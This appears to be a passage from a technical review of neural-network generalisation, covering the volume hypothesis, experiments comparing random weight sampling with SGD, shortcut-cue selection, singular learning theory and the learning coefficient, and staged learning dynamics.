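In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the idea on real networks without the infinite-width approximation. Their guess-and-check method draws random weights until a setting classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, this method and another gradient-free method reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. This supported the volume hypothesis, the claim that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume.

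*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced the result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for such networks. Large weights produce extreme output scores, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the labels are right, and SGD then barely changes the weights. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image networks per method, each fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check's accuracy did not change, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the size of its scores but not which label scores highest.

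They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. SGD made almost all of them generalise better. In these experiments, then, the weights that generalise as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but about the same when found by guess-and-check. Extra depth made the guess-and-check networks generalise worse, and the SGD networks either worse or about the same.

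These experiments used two classes and at most 32 training examples. A random labelling gets all 32 right about once in four billion tries, and each further example doubles the number of tries. Later work in the dispute therefore used methods of estimating volumes that don't depend on a random guess being correct.

### Estimating the density of solutions

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, took such a method from statistical physics, where the logarithm of a volume is an entropy. For a small network that separated points on spirals, weight settings with very high test accuracy filled most of the volume where training error was zero. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), extended the approach to several tasks and networks with up to a million weights. At low training loss, the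 settings that filled the most volume generally performed better than those that SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Yang and colleagues had used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that this explained the disagreement, and measured the range in between. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1, so that volume is simply a number of settings. They wanted g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it with a random walk through weight space:

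1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), and with a count of visits to each pair set to zero.
2. Propose flipping a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)). A move from a pair with an estimate of 1,000 to one with an estimate of 10 always succeeds, while the reverse move succeeds once in 100 tries.
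4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor, initially about 2.718, and add one to its count of visits.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reset the counts, replace the factor by its square root and continue, until the factor is almost exactly 1.

The walk keeps raising the estimates of the pairs it visits most, which makes it less likely to return to them. It visits all pairs equally often only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers, so the final estimates show how common each pair is. To speed this up, the researchers ran several walks on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks, but the longest computation still took 645 hours.

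The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the smallest of the three networks, on ten classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The random-sampling column shows the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
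|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The gap narrowed for every network and dataset from 30 to 300 examples. The trend is less clear from 300 to 600, where SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. At 600 examples, both gradient methods were still at least five points ahead in every case.

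Part of the shrinkage also comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, because two accuracies can't differ by much when both are high. In the table's MNIST rows, with 30 examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell. The shrinking gap makes it plausible that volume matters more with more data, but it does not reach the parity that Yang and colleagues report, and networks with two-valued weights may differ from ordinary ones.

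### What theory proves about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) settled the question mathematically for a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The learner must recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. It represents the table as a product of d weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear operation between them, so d acts as the depth and the size k of the inner matrices as the width. The true table has low rank, so all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. Fitting the known sums does not determine the rest of the table, and the learner generalises if it gets the rest right.

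The first theorem covers increasing width, for operations where reversing the input's sign reverses the output's. As the width k grows, the probability that guess-and-check generalises well approaches that of a single random draw that ignores the training data. With normally distributed weights, the difference is at most of order 1/√k. This happens because a very wide random product behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so fitting the known sums gives no information about anything else. An earlier theorem showed that gradient descent with small starting weights does recover the table in a two-layer linear case. In that case, gradient descent is provably necessary and the volume hypothesis is false.

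The second theorem covers increasing depth and reaches the opposite conclusion. A product of many random matrices is very likely to be close to rank one, meaning that its rows are nearly multiples of a single pattern. If the true table also has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check fits the data but generalises badly falls in proportion to 1/d as the depth d increases. The theorem assumes a linear network with normalised weights and a target of exactly the kind that deep random products tend to produce, so it shows that volume is enough when the architecture's bias matches the problem. Peleg and Hein had found that depth harmed guess-and-check on images, where no such match is guaranteed.

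### Which shortcut fills the most space

All these experiments score solutions by accuracy on familiar kinds of data. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) instead studied which of several rival rules a network learns. They used images of simple objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training images, these four cues always changed together, so a network could label every image correctly using any one of them. The test images varied the cues independently, which revealed the cue the network had learned to use.

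All three architectures tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two relied on it almost exclusively, while the third also responded somewhat to size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking of cues hardly varied across the ten sets of random starting weights used in each experiment. On photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

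The researchers measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest network in one family that could learn to label it with under 1 per cent training error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the networks' preferences, as simplicity bias predicts. Here the bias harms generalisation whenever the simple cue is the wrong one.

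Scimeca and colleagues also concluded that colour solutions fill far more of weight space, but they inferred this from indirect measures. In one test, they took a network that used a given cue, shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while the others drifted towards colour. This test measures a basin of attraction, so its results depend partly on the training method. It also ranked shape above size, although the networks preferred size to shape. In the other test, they joined a colour network to an orientation network by a curved path along which the training loss stayed near zero. Colour determined the networks' answers along most of the path. The length of one path is weak evidence about volume in a space with many thousands of dimensions, but both tests showed a large difference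 between colour and orientation.

### Accurate solutions and solutions with one OOD behaviour

The volume hypothesis concerns all weight settings that perform well on new data from the same source as the training data. In the bracket experiment, all 270 networks perform well on such data, including those that learned Equal-Count and those that learned Nested. Even if these settings filled 99.9 per cent of the volume that fits the training data, we would not know how much of it each rule occupies.

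The posterior makes this precise. If both rules fit the training set S, then P(S) cancels out of their odds:

P_B(Equal-Count | S) / P_B(Nested | S) = P(Equal-Count) / P(Nested).

More training strings on which the rules agree would eliminate inaccurate networks and raise the share that generalises well, but would not change these odds. So Pakman and colleagues' finding that volume becomes a better guide to accuracy with more data does not imply that it becomes a better guide to OOD behaviour. They themselves object that how well a network generalises depends on the test data as well as the training set.

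Sampled and trained networks can also differ despite having equal accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks for modular arithmetic drawn from high-volume regions with networks trained by AdamW, a common relative of SGD. Both kinds generalised perfectly, but after memorising additional noisy data, the high-volume networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks kept about 75 per cent. The AdamW networks were therefore not typical of the high-volume group.

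One way to tie volume to behaviour is to measure the region around a trained network in which the outputs stay nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, do this for networks including a language model with 31 million weights. Their measure covers only the neighbourhood of one network, whereas the odds of a rule depend on every region that implements it. (The local learning coefficient is also local, but describes how fast volume shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens.)

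The Wang–Landau algorithm could in principle measure the full share of weight space that each rule occupies, because its second score doesn't have to be ordinary test accuracy. On the bracket task, the second score could be the network's score on strings such as ")(". Researchers could then compare the resulting volumes with the number of random seeds that lead to each rule, but none of these studies did.

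## Singular learning theory: loss traded against degeneracy

Measuring the share of weight space that a rule occupies is impractical for large networks. In singular learning theory, researchers instead use the shape of the loss near each solution to predict how the posterior divides between solutions as the number of training examples grows.

### What makes a network singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every change to the parameters changes the output, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from a single best setting. The straight line y = ax + b is a regular model, because any change to a or b gives a different line. A model that lacks either property is singular. Neural networks usually lack both, as the rescaling of ReLU units and the toy network's idle second unit illustrate. The best settings then form curves or surfaces, and the loss is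 flat along them.

This changes how Bayesian statistics penalises complexity. In a regular model with d parameters and n training examples, the penalty is (d/2) log n, where log is the natural logarithm. Every solution of a given network has the same d, so this penalty is the same for all of them. In a singular model, degeneracy varies across parameter space, and the penalty varies with it. Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, used algebraic geometry to derive this penalty.

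### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Let L(w) now stand for the population loss, the average over all the data that the source could produce, and Lₙ(w) for the training loss on n examples. Take a local minimum w* of L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Watanabe defined λ for all of weight space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to single solutions.

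Two networks with only two weights, each between −1 and 1, show the difference that degeneracy makes. Suppose first that the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, so

V(ε) = πε,

which gives λ = 1 and m = 1.

Now suppose that the loss is w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. Write s for √ε. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < s. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, w₂ can take any value up to 1 if w₁ is below s, and any value up to s/w₁ otherwise. The area of that quarter is therefore

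s + ∫ₛ¹ (s/w₁) dw₁ = s + s · log(1/s),

and all four quarters together give

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same loss to show that a singular model has far more near-optimal settings than you would expect from its number of weights.

| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
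| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

At points on the cross away from its centre, λ is also 1/2 but m is 1, so the crossing of the two lines contributes only the logarithm.

Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the optimum. In a regular model, λ is d/2. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ the same, although it can change c. Rescaling a unit therefore changes the steepness of the landscape but not λ.

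One function can still have several values of λ. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) considers a network that multiplies its input by three weight matrices in turn. Its output is always zero if any of the matrices is zero. With five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output, the paper's formulas give a λ of 1 if only the last matrix is zero, 1.5 if only the middle one is, and 2.5 if only the first one is. The coefficient also depends on the data. Adding inputs above 1 to the toy network's data would remove the second unit's freedom and raise λ.

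### The free energy formula

In Bayesian learning, the posterior density of a weight setting is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)). The prior φ is the distribution over weights before any data, and the loss has to be the negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct outputs. The unnormalised posterior weight of a region U around w* is

Z = ∫_U exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

and its free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. Watanabe's formula for large n is

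F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Raising the loss by 1/n divides exp(−nLₙ(w)) by about 2.7, so most of Z comes from settings within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is V(1/n), and Z is therefore close to

exp(−nLₙ(w*)) · c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1).

Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

The term nLₙ(w*) measures how badly the solution fits the data, and grows in proportion to n. The term λ log n is a penalty that arises because more data require a closer fit, and the volume of settings that fit closely enough shrinks faster when λ is large. The log log n term comes from the logarithm in the volume and reduces the total only slightly, since log log n is just 2.6 for a million examples. O(1) stands for everything that stays bounded as n grows, including the constant c and the prior's density near w*.

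The coefficient λ also determines how well Bayesian prediction generalises. If the network can represent the true source of the training data exactly, the expected error on new data from that source is about λ/n above the unavoidable minimum.

The proof requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks violate this because the ReLU has a corner at zero. The proof also requires a condition that limits how much the loss varies between examples, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

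### When a better fit wins

For two solutions A and B, subtracting their free energies gives the logarithm of the posterior odds of A over B:

log(P_A / P_B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the odds grow in proportion to n^(λ_B − λ_A), so the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ, and more strongly as data accumulate. With 10,000 examples, a λ_A that is lower than λ_B by 1 multiplies the odds by 10,000.

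Extra strings on which Equal-Count and Nested agree did not change their odds in the earlier calculation because it treated each weight setting as either fitting the data or not. With a graded loss, n examples require a fit to within about 1/n of the minimum. Both regions therefore keep shrinking as n grows, but the one with lower λ shrinks more slowly, so the odds shift in its favor.

A difference of 1 between the two coefficients is small for a network with thousands of weights, so when two solutions have equal loss, the theory usually predicts that nearly all of the posterior lies with one of them. When training runs split between two rules, as they did in the bracket task, either the two coefficients are very close or something outside these leading terms affects the outcome.

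If the losses differ, the amount of data decides. Suppose A is simpler but fits worse, with L_A − L_B = ΔL and λ_B − λ_A = Δλ, both positive. A has more posterior weight as long as nΔL is smaller than Δλ log n, so the preference switches at the critical sample size where

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

With Δλ = 10 and ΔL = 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and n is about 9,100. The switch is abrupt, with the formula giving odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of A at 9,000 examples and about 5 to 1 in favour of B at 9,300. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory from loss to reward, reports that researchers have verified such jumps for Bayesian learning in small models, but that the link to sudden changes during SGD is a conjecture.

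The formula leaves out bounded terms that can change the critical size. They include the prior and, for a rule that many separate circuits implement, the logarithm of the number of circuits. Neither grows with n, but both can be large. If the omitted terms favour A by 5, which multiplies its odds by about 150, the critical size in the example rises from 9,100 to 9,700. If Δλ is 0.5 and ΔL is 0.0005, the ratio is still 1,000, but the same constant raises the critical size to about 19,900. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a LessWrong post, warns that in a network with many weights, the formula's error at realistic amounts of data can be exponentially large.

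The post also objects that the theory assumes exact degeneracy. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2 at its minimum because the squared term dominates close to zero. When w² is above 0.001, the fourth power dominates and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. The change happens at a loss of about one millionth, so with far fewer than a million examples the posterior behaves as though λ were 1/4, and the limiting value of 1/2 is the wrong one to use.

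Joar Skalse makes the related argument in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that classical theory already explains why networks generalise with unlimited data, so a theory of that limit does not address why they generalise from limited data. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the theory's main proponents, replied that only experiments can settle how much data the formula needs. He had found that it worked well with surprisingly little data in small models, but considered the question open for large language models.

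### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by measuring how much the loss rises when the trained weights wander. They sample weights near w* from the density proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where β = 1/log n makes the sampling looser than the true posterior and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w*. The estimate is

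λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

The loss w² shows why this works. Without the pull, the samples' average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is 1/4, which is also correct.

For real networks they draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
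2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch and take a small step downhill.
3. Add a step back towards w*, scaled by γ, and some random noise.
4. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times, discarding the early steps.
5. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The result depends on γ, β, the step size, the batch size and the number of steps. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the choice of γ as a compromise between covering the volume around the minimum and keeping the sampler out of neighbouring minima. If the pull is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull more than the landscape. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tuned the settings separately for five experiments and chose step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003.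 *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* criticises the pull as ad hoc and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices without any nonlinear operation and for which the true values are known from theory. The estimates matched those values in networks with up to 100 million weights, whether the sampler started at a known minimum or at one that SGD had found. Lau and colleagues conjecture that adding the pull leaves the coefficient unchanged, which their experiments support but they have not proved.

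Lakkapragada's estimates matched theory less closely. For networks made of two matrices with r units between 100 inputs and 100 outputs, theory predicts λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is somewhat too low. For polynomials, the estimates fell below half the degree, which is roughly the value for a regular model. High powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are mostly close to zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss, and the sampler treats nearly flat directions as flat. This is a likelier explanation than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials coincide on the short intervals that supplied the data, since two different polynomials cannot agree along a whole interval. The highest-degree polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine.

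Nobody knows the true λ for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks. Such comparisons can reveal differences between networks with similar training losses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the coefficient as a measure of a network's effective complexity.

Estimating λ during training raises a further problem, because training often pauses near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Levine points out that λ is undefined there, because settings with lower loss lie arbitrarily close by and V(ε) does not shrink to zero. The sampler still returns a number, which can be negative if the weights move to lower loss. One replacement Levine proposes uses the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For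 the saddle w₁² − w₂², this volume shrinks in proportion to ε log(1/ε), so the new coefficient would be 1. Whether such a coefficient rises in steps as the loss falls is an open problem even for deep linear networks.

### The gap between the posterior and SGD

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, which ordinary training does not compute. The usual argument connecting the two treats the noise in SGD like the noise in SGLD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD approximately samples from a version of the posterior. The steps must be small, the batches must be random and much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise must vary slowly across weight space and be equally strong in all directions. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, and a higher temperature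 makes the sampling favor low-loss weights less strongly. Gradient descent on the whole dataset has no such noise, so its temperature is zero.

Lau and colleagues found a pattern that fits this picture when they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and greater momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most cases. Noisier training was therefore associated with more degenerate solutions. But the experiment did not compare two known algorithms, so it does not show that λ predicts which one a network will learn.

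Even with the right kind of noise, training may not run long enough to reach the region with the most posterior probability. A region's posterior probability doesn't depend on how hard the region is to reach, but SGD has to cross whatever lies in the way. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains this by the order in which two limits are taken. If noisy training runs forever and the noise is then reduced to zero, the weights settle in the region with the most posterior probability. If the noise is removed first, training can stay forever in the first valley it enters. Adding training examples is also different from adding training steps. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that Watanabe's results concern minima of the population loss as data accumulate, whereas SGD usually works on the loss of one fixed sample.

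Counting how often training runs reach each function has given mixed evidence for the theory. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD usually reached common functions at a rate within a factor of ten of their posterior probability. With their 10,000 examples, a factor of ten is equivalent to a difference of 0.25 in λ, so the theory can still be useful when coefficients differ by much more. The agreement broke down, however, when some labels were random. Free energy has also been a poor guide to timing. Lakkapragada studied grokking, the change from memorising to generalising, in 168 runs of a network learning addition. The drop in estimated free energy was only weakly related to how long the change took. A second experiment on another kind of network was inconclusive.

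Some researchers try to derive the trade-off directly from SGD. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) obtains a free energy with one term from the dynamics of SGD and another that counts the weight settings that correspond to each state. In that account, the number of settings only partly determines where training ends.

### A guarantee that does not need a posterior

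Muta and Imaizumi avoid the question of how training found its weights. They first prove that the number of directions in which the population loss curves upwards at a local minimum is at most 2λ. Fewer such directions mean that the nearby weight settings produce less varied behaviour, which limits how far a network can fit accidents of its training sample. For any weights within a distance δ of a global minimum w₀, they show that with high probability

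population loss − training loss ≤ 96 · √(2λKB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here λ is the coefficient at w₀, B is the largest possible loss near w₀, K describes how quickly the loss on an example can change with the weights, and C is another constant. Choosing a smaller margin η raises the chance that the bound fails. The bound applies equally to weights from SGD and weights from a Bayesian sampler.

The result holds only if the network can represent the true function, the loss is analytic, and training has already ended near a global minimum of the population loss. The term Cδ² does not shrink as data accumulate. The bound is also loose. With λ = 10 and K = B = 1, its first term exceeds the largest possible loss until n passes about 184,000. In the researchers' experiments, the limit on curved directions roughly held for networks with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but the results for ReLU networks were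 unclear. The theorem links low λ to generalisation without assuming a posterior, but it does not show that SGD tends to find solutions with low λ.

### Low λ and simple functions

Skalse's main criticism is that Watanabe's theorems cannot explain why neural networks generalise better than, say, polynomials with just as many parameters. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and its parameter–function map, and the theorems hold for a very wide range of both. A low λ means that many nearby weight settings do almost equally well, and a suitably built model could have a low λ at a complicated function. The criticism would apply even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, and Skalse thinks it roughly does.

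Lau and colleagues responded with an example that confirms the point. Let f₁ be a simple function and f₂ a random lookup table, and let a single weight w between 0 and 1 mix them:

f(x, w) = w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x).

Near w = 0, the model computes the lookup table f₂, and its squared difference from f₂ grows like w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, it computes the simple function f₁, and its squared difference from f₁ grows like 64(1 − w)², so λ is 1/2. If f₁ and f₂ differ by about 1 on average, the weights that reproduce the lookup table with a squared difference below 10⁻⁸ fill about a third of the interval, and those that reproduce the simple function equally well fill about one part in 80,000, so the model is strongly biased towards the random table. Lau and colleagues accept that a preference for low λ does not by itself explain why networks favour simple functions, though they consider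 the example contrived.

In his reply to Skalse, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He agreed that the theory does not answer this, but in his view it reduces the question to why networks have low coefficients on natural data. He also accepted that some popular accounts of the theory had given readers the wrong impression.

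Other replies gave reasons to expect a link between low λ and simplicity in neural networks. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four learns from them, the spare unit gives the solution extra freedom and lowers its λ. Similarly, when two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the point where they meet can slide along the line without changing the function. Skalse agreed that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in these networks, but said that this is an additional assumption because it doesn't follow from the theorems. He prefers to study the parameter–function map directly, as Valle Pérez and colleagues do. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* says that this approach is compatible with singular learning theory, since the map can itself be studied within it.

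λ's dependence on the network is useful for predicting which of two rules the network will learn. Equal-Count's and Nested's coefficients could change rank with depth, as the bracket networks' preferences did, and sampling could test whether they do. But even a correct prediction might be that the network learns the wrong rule. As Levine stresses, nothing in the theory makes the selected solution the intended one rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

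## How gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit equally well

The posterior assigns probability to all the solutions in weight space, but gradient descent starts at one point and follows the local slope. It can therefore find one solution much more often than another with the same loss and volume. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### Two features that always agree

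Suppose that every training example has two features, with values 1 and 2, and that the target is always 1. A linear model outputs w₁ + 2w₂, so it fits the data whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Zhao used the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 to illustrate implicit bias. The first feature contributes w₁ to the output and the second contributes 2w₂, and any weights that satisfy the equation give zero loss. The choice of weights matters on an out-of-distribution input such as (1, 0), where the features no longer have their usual ratio and the output is w₁.

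Let r be the error, 1 − w₁ − 2w₂, and let the loss be r²/2. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηr to w₁ and 2ηr to w₂, so the weights always move along the direction (1, 2). If both weights start at zero, w₂ stays twice as large as w₁ until the error reaches zero at w₁ = 1/5 and w₂ = 2/5. The first feature then contributes 1/5 of the model's output and the second contributes 4/5.

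Moving the weights in the direction (2, −1) leaves w₁ + 2w₂ unchanged, so the slope of the loss in that direction is always zero. Training therefore never changes the component of the starting weights in that direction. This is one way the random seed affects behaviour. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output on (1, 0) averages 0.2 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Weight decay would remove this variation, as it did in the toy network with an idle unit.

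We can instead write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and its feature. With very small steps, by the time w₁ has grown by a factor of k, w₂ has grown by a factor of k².

| Model | Starting w₁ and w₂ | Final w₁ and w₂ | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
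| Linear | 0.8 and −0.4 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Linear | −0.2 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Squared | 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0.007 and 0.496 | 0.007 |
| Squared | 0.0001 and 0.00000001 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 |

When both weights start at the same tiny value, the larger feature contributes more than 99 per cent of the squared model's output. When they start at 0.1, the two features contribute in exactly the same proportions as in the linear model started from zero, so the bias depends on the size of the starting weights as well as on the squaring. The tiny start also makes the outcome less sensitive to the random seed. For the two features to contribute equally, w₂ would have to start 10,000 times smaller than w₁.

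Real networks multiply weights from successive layers instead of squaring them. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, analyse the simplest case, in which each effective weight is a product w = uv. Infinitely small steps never change u² − v², so this difference preserves a trace of the starting weights. A real SGD step multiplies it by

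1 − η²g²,

where g is the slope of the batch's loss with respect to w. With η = 0.01 and g = 1, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps. As it approaches zero, u and v become equal in size and the model behaves like the squared one, with a preference for weights near zero. The erosion stops if the network fits every example exactly, because g is then zero. Aladrah and colleagues also reversed the procedure and designed a model whose weights tend towards −1 or 1 without any penalty in the loss.

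### Learning one pattern at a time

The squared model relies on one feature because that feature grows faster and removes the error before the other has grown much. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the timing of this kind of growth for deep linear networks. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, and gave each a strength s. If a is the amount of a mode that a two-layer network has learned, and its two layers start in balance, then

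τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. The time needed to go from a₀ to a is

t = (τ/2s) · log[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))].

If a strong mode with s = 1 and a weak one with s = 0.25 both start at one millionth, the strong mode is half learned at 6.9τ and 90 per cent learned at 8τ. By then the network has learned only about 0.02 per cent of the weak mode, which reaches 10 per cent at 20.5τ and 50 per cent at 24.9τ. The loss therefore falls, stays almost level for a long time while the weights are near a saddle, and then falls again.

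If the network has enough hidden units and trains long enough, it learns both modes, so the order in which it learns them does not affect the final function. With too few units, it learns only the strongest modes. The order also matters when one feature can replace another, as in the two-feature example, because the slower feature stops growing once the faster one has removed the error.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to networks with ReLU units, convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) and attention. It starts from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one, for example when its spare units are set to zero. If the loss has zero slope at the narrow network's weights, it also has zero slope at the matching weights of the wide network.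 Such a point is usually a saddle, because the wide network can still improve by using a spare unit. Training can therefore move from a solution that needs one unit to one that needs two, and so on. In this theory, a function is simple if the architecture can express it with few units, so the meaning of "simple" changes with the architecture.

The cause of the delays also differs between architectures. In linear networks, the data determine the order of learning, because stronger modes grow faster in all units at once. In a simplified form of attention, the heads grow at different times because their starting weights differ. Their growth resembles dv/dt = v², which amplifies small early advantages. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the second has reached only 0.04 when the first reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues confirmed two consequences of this difference in simulations. Making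 all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in attention. Adding units shortened the plateaus in attention but had little effect in linear networks. Which head grows first does not by itself affect the function the network learns, because heads, like hidden units, are interchangeable.

The analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, and not all networks learn in stages. Large random starting weights generally prevent staged learning, and networks with the smooth tanh operation probably do not show it in general. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which training leaves the first saddle when a deep ReLU network starts with small weights. In the best escape direction, the strongest pattern in the weight matrix of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong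 as any other, so it is at least twice as strong in layer 16.

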